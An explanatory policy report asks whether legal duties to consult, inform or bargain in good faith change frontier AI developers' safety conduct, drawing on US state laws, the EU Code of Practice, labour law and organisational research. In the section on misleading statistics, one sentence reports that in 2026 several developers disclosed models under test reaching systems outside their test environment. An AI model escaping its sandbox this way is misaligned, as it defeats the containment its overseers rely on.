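# Do legal duties to consult on AI safety change what developers do?

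## What a duty to consult requires, and how to tell whether it works

A duty to consult is a legal duty to seek and consider another party's views before making a decision, though the party that consults still makes the decision. Employers in many countries owe such duties to their workers, and public authorities often owe them to people who live near a planned road or mine. Since 2024, lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have passed the first laws on the safety of the most capable AI models. These laws also mainly regulate process, in that developers choose most of their own safety measures but must describe, justify and report on them. Whether duties of this kind change what developers do is an open and mostly empirical question.

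Suppose a company plans to release a new model in three weeks, and a law requires it to discuss its safety measures beforehand with a regulator or an elected body of its own staff. At the meeting, the regulator or staff body objects that the company spent only two days testing whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and tested it only in English. The company can still legally release the model on the planned date. It might run more tests anyway, because the objection was a good one or because refusing would be awkward to explain later. Or it might ask a lawyer to write four pages on why two days were enough. Either way, the company has held its meeting, and an outsider who sees only the minutes may not be able to tell which happened.

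### The terms

The duty in this example is a *procedural duty*, meaning that the law fixes a process, such as informing, discussing or giving reasons, but leaves the result open. A rule that forbade the release of any model scoring above a set mark on a test of weapons knowledge would fix the result. A *duty to consult* is a procedural duty to hear someone else's views before deciding. Timing matters because a company that has already signed contracts for a launch can still hold a meeting, but it has little left to decide.

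*Good faith* means taking part in a discussion willing to change one's mind. Nobody can observe that willingness, so a court or regulator has to judge it from conduct, such as whether the company shared test results early enough for anyone to read them, and whether it answered objections or only noted them. Good faith doesn't require agreement, so a company that listens, explains its decision and goes ahead may still have acted in good faith.

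A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In the example, the top claim might be that the model gives a novice no meaningful help towards a biological weapon when the public uses it through the company's website. The supporting argument might be that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and that filters catch requests for the rest. Test results would have to support both points. A safety case is more useful than a general assurance because a critic can point to the step that fails. Here the critic would point to the evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, since two days of testing in English can't show much about what it knows.

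If the company runs the extra tests, that is *substantive compliance*, a real change in safety decisions, practices or harms rather than in documents. *Symbolic compliance* means adopting the visible forms that a law requires, such as policies and committees, without changing conduct. The lawyer's four pages are a *post hoc justification*, an argument built to support a decision already made. If the company decided that "safety measures" covers only its filters and not its testing, and so declined to discuss the tests, that would be *technical evasion*, reading a duty's terms so narrowly that conduct need not change.

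### A ladder of duties

Laws can demand more or less than consultation. The main options form a rough ladder, in which each rung gives outsiders more formal power than the one below:

1. **Publish.** The developer puts its safety rules or test results where anyone can read them. It owes no reply to those who do.
2. **Inform.** The developer sends specified information to a particular body, which may have the expertise to question it.
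3. **Consult.** The developer invites that body's views while the decision is still open, and considers them.
4. **Bargain in good faith.** Both sides make proposals and respond to the other's, with the aim of agreeing. Either may in the end refuse.
5. **Submit a safety case for acceptance.** The developer still picks its own measures and writes its own argument, but it can't go ahead until a regulator accepts the argument. Some offshore oil regulators work this way.
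6. **Obtain approval.** The regulator decides whether the model may go out, and may set the criteria itself.

The big step is from requiring bargaining to requiring acceptance, because that is where someone other than the developer gains the power to stop a release.

The ladder ranks formal power, not effect. An understaffed regulator might accept every safety case it receives, while a developer might change its plans because it fears how journalists will report a published test result. The ladder also leaves out audits and fines, because a legislature can attach them to any rung.

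### Where current AI rules stand

No frontier AI law now in force in California or the European Union requires a developer to discuss safety norms as such in good faith, and none bars release until a regulator has accepted a safety case. The New York and Illinois laws that take effect in 2027 impose neither requirement. General labour law can cover some related matters, such as when an employer introduces an AI tool, but it governs work rather than the safety of models.

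California's law, SB 53, requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a *safety framework*, meaning its own rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The main section, as printed in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), lists ten topics on which the developer must describe its approach. The developer must also publish a report on each new model by the day of release. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, which puts California on the second rung. The section contains no duty to consult, no safety case and no approval step. The phrase "good faith" appears in it once, in an exception for false statements made honestly and reasonably. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill a "very light-touch approach", which seems fair.

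New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also gives rulemaking power to a new state office (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so its requirements could still grow. Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent auditor of their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit duty starts on 1 January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), but a yearly compliance audit falls far short of a review before each release.

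The EU comes closest to requiring a safety case. Its AI Act sets broad duties, and developers can sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show how they meet them. A signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies in detail why a model's risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. But the signatory sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the report is due only by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime. The Code does not require the AI Office to accept the justification before the model goes on the market. Apart from formal external evaluations, a signatory must describe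 whether input from outsiders, including governments, influences its decision to proceed, but it could comply by saying that it does not.

The European Commission holds technical compliance dialogues with developers, which it describes as its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The Act also lets the AI Office open a more formal "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests information under Article 91 or corrective measures under Article 93. The regulator chooses whether to open that dialogue, and neither article obliges a developer to seek one before a release.

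The closest thing in wording to a duty to discuss safety norms is a White House accord that creates no legal requirement. The heads of six companies signed it on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards. Bills in Congress would mandate evaluation before release, but according to Tam's *United States*, a survey of American rules from late 2026, none has become law.

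| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Highest rung | What puts it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Inform | Risk summaries and incident reports to a state office |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Inform | Incident reports to a state office |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties a year later | Inform, with a yearly audit | Incident reports to the state |
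| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Inform, with detailed reasons | Model report to the AI Office by release |
| White House accord | Voluntary | None | A promise of regular meetings |

### Four places to look for an effect

If a legislature enacted a real duty to consult, the duty could affect developers' documents, their decisions, their working practices or the harms that result. A change in one of these might not lead to a change in the next.

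Documents are the easiest evidence to observe, but the weakest evidence that a law changed what developers do. A law that demands safety frameworks will produce them, but many companies had already promised to write them. Twenty AI firms signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, compared nine frameworks and found that the American bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. A developer that has a safety framework after such a law passes might well have had one anyway.

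Documents can still be useful even if they don't change what developers release. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. Documents can also bind developers. In California, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to one million dollars per violation, as *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains, so stricter wording in a framework gives the state more to enforce.

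Better evidence comes from the company's decisions about whether to release the model, when, to whom and with what restrictions. The EU Code lists what a signatory should do if it finds a risk unacceptable, with options that include restricting the release, adding safeguards or withdrawing the model. It is hard to know what the company would have done without the consultation. Comparing a dated plan from before the consultation with the decision after it would help a great deal. The developer's own account is less useful. Signatories must report how they decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators' input informed the decision, but a company that wants to look responsive has good reason to credit its critics with a change it would have made anyway.

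Working practices are what staff do between the big decisions. One example is how long outside testers get with a model. According to Kodama and Chen, the Code recommends at least twenty business days. Another is whether the executive who monitors risk also runs the product teams. The Code treats separating the two roles as part of the standard arrangement. An observer with access can check such practices, and changing them will affect every later model, while delaying a launch affects only one. But they can also become a formality, as when a risk committee meets every month and never sends anything back.

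A duty to consult is meant to reduce harm, but nobody can measure its effect on catastrophic harms soon enough to judge whether it works. CSIS puts the usual American threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of such an event were 2% a year and that consultation cut it to 1%. Even with such a large improvement, the chance of a decade without a catastrophe would rise only from about 82% to 90%, so ten years without one would be almost no evidence that the duty had worked. Researchers therefore have to study smaller incidents and near misses, or fields such as workplace safety where injuries are common enough to count. Those other fields provide better statistics, but researchers have to guess how far the findings apply to AI.

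### How the numbers can mislead

Firms that choose to consult may already be safer. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU Code and Meta did not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. If the signatories have fewer incidents over the next two years, the Code may be the reason, but it's also possible that companies with stronger safety teams found it easier to sign. The bias can also run the other way. A regulator with limited staff will probably focus on the developers that worry it most, and a naive study would then find that talking to regulators is associated with danger. The usual remedy is to look for a cut-off that firms don't choose. California's stricter duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, so one could compare developers just above and just below that line. This works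 well with thousands of firms, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier AI developers.

Consultation can also increase reports of harm while reducing the harm itself. The number of recorded incidents is the number that happened multiplied by the share that someone reported. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year and staff report 30% of them, so 30 are recorded. A consultation duty then gives staff a safe place to raise problems. Incidents fall to 80, but staff now report 60% of them, so 48 are recorded. The recorded count has risen by 60% even though harm has fallen by a fifth. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in 2026 Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed cases in which models under test had reached systems outside the test environment. A count of such disclosures can't show whether models have become more capable or companies more candid. Changes in reporting have less effect on counts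 of harms that are hard to hide, such as deaths, and on the results of audits that are equally thorough every year.

Incidents might also have fallen without the law. The standard check is to subtract the change among firms that the law doesn't cover from the change among firms that it does. If yearly incidents drop from 40 to 28 at covered firms and from 40 to 31 at similar uncovered firms, at most 3 of the 12 fewer incidents can be attributed to the law, and even that assumes the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. This check is hard to apply to frontier AI because there are hardly any uncovered firms. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, and most of the same companies are also subject to EU rules. The effects of each law are also hard to isolate because so much happened in the same year. California's law took effect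 in January 2026. In April Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and in June the White House set up voluntary government testing before release. The European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August, and the White House accord followed in September. A developer that doubled its testing time that October had at least five possible reasons, only some of which were legal duties.

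## How a duty to talk can change conduct, and how it can be evaded

One way to judge whether a consultation changed a developer's plans is to look for the signs that each way it could have done so would leave. If the company learned something at the meeting, someone should be able to name the fact. If it changed its plans because a fine was likely, it would probably keep the original plans in a place with no fine. Nearly all the evidence on how consultation changes conduct comes from factories, clinics, courts and psychology laboratories, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

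### Four routes to real change

The most hopeful possibility is that the company learns something from the talks. In *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, Freeman and Lazear (1995) studied when this should happen with works councils, the elected bodies that employers in much of Western Europe must inform and consult. They concluded that talking helps when each side knows something relevant that the other does not, and when the talks don't take too long. They illustrate the trade-off with American football. A team with 30 seconds left can run two plays without stopping, or stop to confer and run only one. If an unplanned play scores 29% of the time, two of them give a 49.6% chance of at least one score, so conferring is just worthwhile if it raises the chance on the single play to 50%. In the simplest version of their model, a meeting is worthwhile when p > 1 − (1 − r)^(1 + j), where p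 is the chance of success after a meeting, r is the chance per attempt without one, and j is the number of attempts the meeting uses up.

The gain vanishes if both sides already know the same things, or if what they know is irrelevant to the decision. The company that tested its model for two days, in English only, for help with biological weapons learns very little from a regulator who merely feels that two days is short. A regulator who knows that similar models answer such questions more freely in other languages gives the company a reason to test again. Freeman and Lazear give an example of a useful exchange. A large firm told its council that it had to save a certain sum to maintain an engineering facility, and left the workers to find the money. Schemes that managers had thought infeasible proved workable. The example comes from interviews with managers, so it shows that this can happen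 but not how often.

A law may be needed to make firms consult even when consultation would help them. Freeman and Lazear's explanation is that a council also increases the workers' share of whatever the firm gains, and owners may prefer a larger share of a smaller total. Many American firms set up councils voluntarily in the 1920s. At their peak these covered about a tenth of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities, but most firms abandoned them over the following decade. An AI company could likewise value what its critics know and still not want to consult them regularly, since they would also use the consultations to ask for delays.

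Having to explain a plan can also help the people who made it see its weaknesses before anyone criticises it. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some participants expected their answers to stay confidential. Others expected to defend their views to another participant. The experimenters described this person as liberal to some, as conservative to others, and told the rest nothing. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before taking a position, and others did so afterwards. Those who wrote first and did not know their listener's views were the most self-critical and tried to anticipate objections. Those who knew the listener's politics shifted their stated views towards the listener's.

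Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. The kind that helps comes before the decision, from an audience people respect and whose views they don't know. Regulators will find those conditions hard to meet. An agency that publishes detailed guidance has made its views known, and developers may then tell it what it wants to hear instead of thinking harder about the risk. Even that might be an improvement if the guidance is good.

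Some evidence comes from a randomised trial outside the laboratory, reported in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016). When one group of clinicians prescribed an antibiotic, they saw an alert with the guidelines and a request to justify the prescription. Inappropriate prescribing fell by 7 percentage points more with the prompt than without it, according to a review, *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*. A smaller pilot by the same researchers had found no significant effect, but its estimate was so imprecise that the prompt could have more than halved the odds of prescribing or more than doubled them. A company three weeks from a launch has much more to lose by admitting that its reasons are poor than a doctor, who loses almost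 nothing by dropping a prescription.

Consultation can also give information to people who will use it against the company. The best evidence here concerns publicity. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a common rule for issuing press releases about workplaces whose safety penalties passed a cut-off of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared what happened around workplaces on either side of the cut-off, which are otherwise much alike. One press release improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Violations at other companies within about three miles fell by 73%, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Injuries also fell.

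However, Johnson's 2017 draft of *Regulation by Shaming* found the improvement only in areas where unions were strong, whether or not the workplace itself had a union. This is probably because workers can use a press release as leverage only if they are able to bargain. Publicity about an AI company's testing would similarly need people who could use it to put pressure on the company, perhaps staff who could leave or customers who could cancel. It would also need comparable content. OSHA's press releases described serious violations that its own inspectors had found, whereas AI developers mostly report on themselves.

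A company may also change its plans simply because refusing would leave it worse off. If it can't proceed until it has consulted, the people it consults can slow it down, and it may make concessions to proceed sooner. In the interviews that Freeman and Lazear used, nearly every manager named delay as a major drawback of consulting a council. This delay gives a council influence even when management keeps the final say.

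A fine can enforce a duty to consult if it is large enough. In March 2022 the British company P&O Ferries dismissed 786 seafarers without consulting their unions. Euronews' *P&O Ferries* (2022) reported that its chief executive, Peter Hebblethwaite, told a parliamentary committee that the company had undoubtedly had a duty to consult and had chosen not to, because it knew the unions would never agree. Parliament had meant the duty to make employers talk to unions, but P&O instead offered each worker 13 weeks' salary in lieu of consultation. Unions said that the replacement crews earned £1.81 an hour, about a fifth of the British minimum wage. Lloyd's List's *Law-breaking P&O Ferries set to escape penalties over seafarer sackings* described a gap in the law that let the company avoid unlimited fines.

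### Two routes to no change

Hebblethwaite also told the committee that a consultation "would have been a sham", and he may well have been right. A company that has made up its mind can use every meeting the law requires to justify that decision, without anyone lying. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who had already committed themselves to a position put most of their mental effort into justifying it. The researchers had predicted that expecting to face a listener would make this worse, since people then have their image to protect as well as their self-respect, and the results supported this prediction.

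A duty to give reasons could therefore cause some harm if it applies only after a decision has been made. An engineer who privately doubted that two days of testing was enough might lose that doubt while helping to write four pages arguing that it was. A well-known example from engineering is the safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, whose writers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

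P&O also tried something close to technical evasion. Before Hebblethwaite's admission, the British government had warned P&O that it might have broken a separate rule requiring it to notify the authorities before mass dismissals. P&O replied that it did not believe it had broken the law, because all eight ships were registered abroad, in the Bahamas, Bermuda and Cyprus. Three companies in Jersey employed the crews. An AI developer could make similar arguments wherever its duties depend on what counts as a new model or a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI's reading of its own safety framework has already raised this problem.

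Technical evasion is easier to catch than post hoc justification, because the company has to state its reading of the law and a court can reject it. A justification invented after the decision may contain the same arguments as an honest one.

### How forms came to count as compliance

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the main theory of how organisations can satisfy a law for decades with measures that exist mainly on paper. Her 1992 article on civil rights law, summarised in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, starts with the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Employers had to work out for themselves what compliance meant, so they set up equal-opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. These spread from firm to firm until every respectable employer was expected to have them. Many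 had little effect. Some companies, for example, gave the new offices no real authority to change how managers behaved.

Edelman's more surprising claim was that judges began to accept the forms as proof of compliance, although the statutes did not require any particular form. She called this *legal endogeneity*, because the law takes its idea of compliance from the organisations it is supposed to regulate. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the claim in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. They defined deference as a judge treating a policy or procedure as a sign that the employer had not discriminated, without seriously asking whether it worked. District courts deferred in between 20% and 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s, rising to more than 35% by 1999. In the federal appeals courts,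 the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000), an employee said that her supervisor had harassed her. Under the company's policy, she was to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and she had no guarantee against retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem with reporting but ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do". In an earlier case, *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital* (1984), an appeals court counted it against a dismissed worker that he had not used the grievance procedure, even though the personnel director had told him that using it would be useless.

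Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same sample to study who won. With other features of the case held constant, each policy or procedure that a judge deferred to without checking whether it was adequate was associated with a drop of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. The drop was nearly as large as for each one that a judge had examined and found adequate.

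The study can't prove that deference caused the losses. A judge who had already decided for the employer might mention the policy only to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the link between deference and losses. The link held among opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest for liberal judges, who otherwise tend to favour employees. It was also about as strong when employers asked for judgment without a trial in cases that turned on intent. In those rulings, judges may not draw inferences against the employee, but they draw one when they treat a policy as evidence of innocence. Krieger and colleagues suspect that judges often use the policy as a mental shortcut without noticing.

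Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when employees had little power and when the judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's motive. A duty to consult in good faith raises the same problem, because good faith is also a state of mind. An official who must decide whether an AI company really listened will be tempted to rely on the number of meetings and the minutes, especially if the company knows far more about the technology.

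The evidence from AI itself is weaker. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on responsible AI practitioners in companies, found that they often criticise rules that add to their burden without a matching effect. It warns that new committees and documents can become symbolic if they don't shape product decisions. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) applies Edelman's theory to AI companies' policies, training courses and review boards. The practitioners' complaints are direct evidence about AI, but only of what practitioners think. The claim that courts will mistake such measures for real compliance comes from employment law, and AI safety statutes are too new to test it.

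### When the forms gain force

A formality that changes nothing at first may still matter later. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), which discusses Edelman's 2016 book on civil rights law, considers under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective. At least some evidence bears on this question.

A written policy can become evidence against the organisation that wrote it. In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a company said its policy against nepotism prevented it from promoting a woman whose husband also worked there. She won after the court examined the policy and how the company had used it. The company had not applied it to many men whose wives worked there, and had never mentioned it to her until she complained. Her promotion would not have breached its terms either. The company probably did not write the policy with that use in mind, but the court could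 still compare the company's conduct with it. California's law already allows the same comparison with safety frameworks. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* similarly argues that version histories and change logs let people review a decision afterwards even if they had no influence on it at the time.

Specific goals also help if someone holds the organisation to them. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research on agreements in which employers accepted goals and timetables for hiring or promoting women and minorities. These agreements increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little and may even have harmed minority groups. In the testing example, a company's promise to test for ten days in five languages before each release would be closer to the timetables than a promise to "test thoroughly", which would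 resemble the training courses, because an outsider could check whether the company had kept it.

Regulators can also make a company more likely to keep a promise by watching whether it does. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that had promised to police themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, or if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities that volunteer unprompted may simply have been keener in the first place, so the second finding doesn't establish that threats backfire. Short and Toffel think that self-regulation cannot replace deterrence. They also found that facilities with poor records, which a regulator would most like to change, were significantly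 less likely to keep their promises.

### The choice in numbers

A small model shows how these forces interact. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that a real change costs a company C, mostly in extra testing and delay. The change also brings the company a benefit B, such as an accident avoided, which it may not know about until someone points it out. A paper response costs J. A reviewer sees through the paper with probability q, and the company then suffers a loss L. A company that only wants to keep its expected costs down will make the real change if

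C − B < J + qL.

Let C = 10, J = 1 and L = 20, and suppose at first that the company sees no benefit in changing, so B = 0.

| Situation | Net cost of real change (C − B) | Expected cost of paper (J + qL) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reviewer, q = 0.2 | 10 | 5 | Writes paper |
| Better reviewer, q = 0.5 | 10 | 11 | Changes |
| Weak reviewer, loss doubled to 40 | 10 | 9 | Writes paper |
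| Weak reviewer, but the company learns that B = 6 | 4 | 5 | Changes |

With these numbers, a good argument works where doubling the penalty doesn't. Other numbers would change this result. A loss of 50 would have been enough even with the weak reviewer, and learning that B was only 4 would not have been. But in this model, a penalty has little effect if nobody can tell a bad safety argument from a good one. If reviewers accept any document that looks professional, as many judges did with employment policies, then q is zero and paper costs 1 however large the fine is.

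The routes to real change act on different terms. Learning something new raises B. Having to give reasons may also raise B, and it raises J when a weak plan is hard to defend. Disclosure raises q because it adds readers, one of whom may spot the flaw. Delay and fines raise L. A company that succeeds with a narrow reading of the law avoids the choice altogether and pays only for some legal advice.

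The model leaves out a good deal. P&O refused to consult, wrote no paper response and paid a known price, so a fuller model would need a third option. Costs also change over time, since extra tests might cost 3 if the company plans them months ahead and 30 in the week before launch. A company can also make its paper response more convincing by spending more on it, so q partly depends on J.

More seriously, the model assumes that discussion simply reveals B. A company that expects to produce paperwork may send a lawyer to the meeting instead of an engineer, and so never learn what B is. The people involved may also convince themselves that B is small, as Tetlock's committed participants would probably have done.

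Reviewers can also mistake a real change for mere paperwork and penalize it. If that happens with probability f, the company changes only if C − B + fL < J + qL. With the better reviewer (q = 0.5) and f = 0.2, changing costs 14 and paperwork costs 11, so the company goes back to paperwork. Larger fines then help only if reviewers penalize paperwork more often than real change (q > f).

Finally, B includes only the company's own gains. If a release harms people who can't recover their losses from the company, avoiding that harm adds nothing to B. The company could then correctly calculate that paper is cheaper, even when the extra tests would be worth far more than 10 to everyone else.

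## What the duty to bargain in good faith can and cannot require

American employers have owed their workers' unions a duty to bargain since 1935. This duty is on the fourth rung of the ladder of duties, above any duty in the AI safety laws of California, New York, Illinois or the EU. Officials and judges have spent decades working out how to tell whether a negotiator is sincere. Nearly all their cases come from hospitals, factories and other ordinary workplaces, so we can infer only by analogy how a similar duty might affect AI developers.

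### What the employer has to do

Section 8(a)(5) of the *National Labor Relations Act* (1935) makes it an unfair labor practice for an employer to refuse to bargain with its employees' representatives. A federal agency, the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), enforces the Act. By 1947 a House committee thought the Board had begun to judge what concessions employers ought to make, as Justice Hugo Black explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *H. K. Porter Co. v. NLRB* (1970). Congress therefore added a definition of bargaining, section 8(d). Both sides must "meet at reasonable times and confer in good faith" about wages, hours and other terms and conditions of employment, and must put any agreement in writing if either side asks. Neither has to accept a proposal or make a concession.

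The NLRB's *Bargaining in good faith with employees' union representative* lists what the duty to bargain in good faith requires of employers. An employer must give the union any information it requests that is relevant to the talks. It can't bypass the union and deal directly with staff. It also can't change wages, hours or working conditions until the two sides either agree or reach *impasse*, when they have made enough good-faith effort and still can't agree. There are a few exceptions, such as an economic emergency that demands prompt action. At impasse, the employer may impose terms from its last offer. If the union thinks the employer declared impasse too early, it can file a charge, and the Board decides from the history of the negotiations whether the two sides had reached impasse.

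The duty gets much of its force from the freeze on existing terms, which stops an employer from changing them until it has bargained to impasse. But an employer that is happy with those terms can lose little by dragging the talks out. Suppose a similar rule covered an AI company's safety testing. A company that wanted to cut testing from ten days to two would have to keep testing for ten days until it had bargained to impasse. But if testing already took two days and staff wanted ten, it would stay at two while the talks continued.

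### Hard bargaining and surface bargaining

An employer may bargain hard, but it may not engage in *surface bargaining*, which means going through the motions without trying to reach an agreement. Both can produce the same record of meetings and rejected proposals. According to the NLRB's *Employer/Union Rights and Obligations*, a party must show "a present intention to find a basis for agreement", and the Board judges this from the totality of the circumstances. It considers whether the party will meet at reasonable times and whether its negotiator has authority to make decisions. It may also consider conduct away from the table. A developer that sent a negotiator with no power to change a launch date would do badly on this test.

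A dispute at George Washington University Hospital shows how the Board decides whether a party has bargained in good faith. The hospital's contract with a healthcare workers' union ran out in 2016, and the two sides negotiated until 2018. Midpage's *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. NLRB* (2025) summarises the hospital's three core proposals as a broad clause on management's rights, a ban on strikes and an end to binding arbitration. The union objected that these terms would leave workers worse off than having no contract.

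In a 1952 case in FindLaw's collection, the Supreme Court held that an employer does not break the law merely by bargaining for a clause that reserves matters such as hiring and discipline to management. In *District Hospital Partners, L.P. v. National Labor Relations Board* (2025), the problem was the combination of a hospital's proposals. Unions often give up strikes in exchange for arbitration, but the hospital wanted its workers to give up both while management kept wide powers to decide things alone. The Board found bad faith, and a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the finding on 27 June 2025. *DC Circ. Backs NLRB Ruling In GWU Hospital Bargaining Case* (Ryan, 2025) reports that the judges saw enough evidence that the hospital had made its offers without expecting a deal.

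Officials can sometimes infer a party's state of mind from what it offers, but they don't always agree. According to Labor Relations Update (2025), an administrative law judge found surface bargaining at the hospital, a divided Board reversed that finding in 2021, and the Board later vacated its own decision and found bad faith in 2024. The appeals court ruled about seven years after the talks had ended. If a regulator took that long to decide whether an AI developer had really listened, hardly anyone would probably still be using the model by then.

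The Board could also measure the hospital's offers against the rights that workers have without a contract. An AI regulator would have no such baseline for judging a developer's answer to an objection about testing. The nearest substitute might be the developer's earlier practice. If the developer had tested its last three models for ten days each and now defended two days for a more capable one, an official could reasonably ask what had changed.

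### What happens when an employer breaks the duty

The main limit on the Board's remedies comes from a dispute over union dues. In 1961 the Board certified the United Steelworkers as the union at the H. K. Porter Company's plant in Danville, Virginia. The union asked the company to deduct members' dues from their wages. Porter already made deductions for insurance, taxes and charity, and it deducted dues at some other plants, but it refused at Danville because it was "not going to aid and comfort the union". The Board found that Porter had refused solely to prevent any contract, and in 1966 an appeals court upheld an order to bargain in good faith.

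Porter then offered to discuss other ways of collecting the dues, while the union insisted on the deduction. The Board's regional director decided that Porter had complied with the order. After more litigation, the Board ordered Porter in 1968 to grant the deduction.

The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that order in 1970. It held that the Board can make the parties negotiate but can't make either of them agree to any particular term, since the Act rests on "private bargaining under governmental supervision of the procedure alone". Black accepted that the Board's powers might be too weak but said that only Congress could expand them. Two dissenting justices would have allowed the order in the rare case where an employer has no business or bargaining reason for refusing a term other than to avoid a contract. More than eight years had passed since the Steelworkers' certification, which Black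 attributed chiefly to the skill of Porter's negotiators in using every opportunity for delay.

The appeals court thought that imposing the deduction might be the only way to be sure that Porter had given up its illegal intent. An order to bargain in good faith can't provide that assurance, because an employer that has already pretended to bargain may just pretend more convincingly. But the Supreme Court's answer also has some merit, because an agency that can write terms into a contract to punish insincerity gains power over those terms whenever it judges a party insincere.

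Money could also deter employers from refusing to bargain, but the Board has mostly not used it. When an employer refuses to bargain because it disputes the union's election victory, and then loses that dispute, the Board orders it to stop refusing, to bargain and to post a notice about workers' rights, as the law firm Franczek explains. The employer owes nothing for the raises that workers might have won in the meantime. On 26 February 2026 the Board declined to change this, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Board Declines Strengthening Refusal-to-Bargain Remedies* (2026). *NLRB Declines to Overrule Ex‑Cell‑O* (Zhang and Grow, 2026) reports that Jennifer Abruzzo, the Board's former general counsel, had asked it, in a case about Longmont United Hospital, to overrule the 1970 precedent behind the rule.

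In the earlier model, L is the company's loss when a reviewer recognizes a paper response. Under these rules, L is often legal fees and an order to do what the company already owed. When L is this low, an employer that cares only about cost has little reason to stop giving sham responses, even if the Board catches every one. The union can raise L by striking, which is one reason the same legal duty can have much more effect at one workplace than at another.

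### How often the talks produce a contract

The duty is tested hardest when workers have just voted for a union and have no contract to fall back on. Cooke (1985), in *Union Organizing and Public Policy*, used surveys of more than 200 union representatives to study unions that won elections in 1979 and 1980. He found that 23% in Indiana and 28% in a national sample failed to get a first contract, and he put the general failure rate at 25% to 30%.

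Cooke found that unions were substantially less likely to get a contract when the employer refused to bargain. Delays while the Board dealt with employers' objections to the election also sharply reduced their chances, as did illegal firings of union activists. But some other influences had nothing to do with good faith. Unions did better where more workers had voted for them, at firms that paid well for their industry, and at firms where the same union already had a contract for another group of workers.

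Bronfenbrenner's *Successful Union Strategies for Winning Certification Elections and First Contracts* (1991) reported on 100 chief negotiators whose unions had won elections in 1986 and 1987. Eighty of them got a first contract, a higher rate than Cooke found. But she followed the talks for more than two years and thought that earlier studies had stopped counting too soon. Some of the negotiations those studies counted as failures may have led to contracts later.

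Her account of the other 20 workplaces shows how little a failure rate says about bad faith.

| What happened | Workplaces |
|---|---|
| Workers voted the union out | 6 |
| The plant closed | 4 |
| The employer withdrew recognition after turnover and loss of support | 4 |
| The union gave up after trying to bargain | 4 |
| Talks were still going on | 2 |

An employer's stalling could have caused several of these, since workers may well turn against a union that has won them nothing, but it could also have caused none of them. Most of the plants that closed had been in poor financial condition long before the election.

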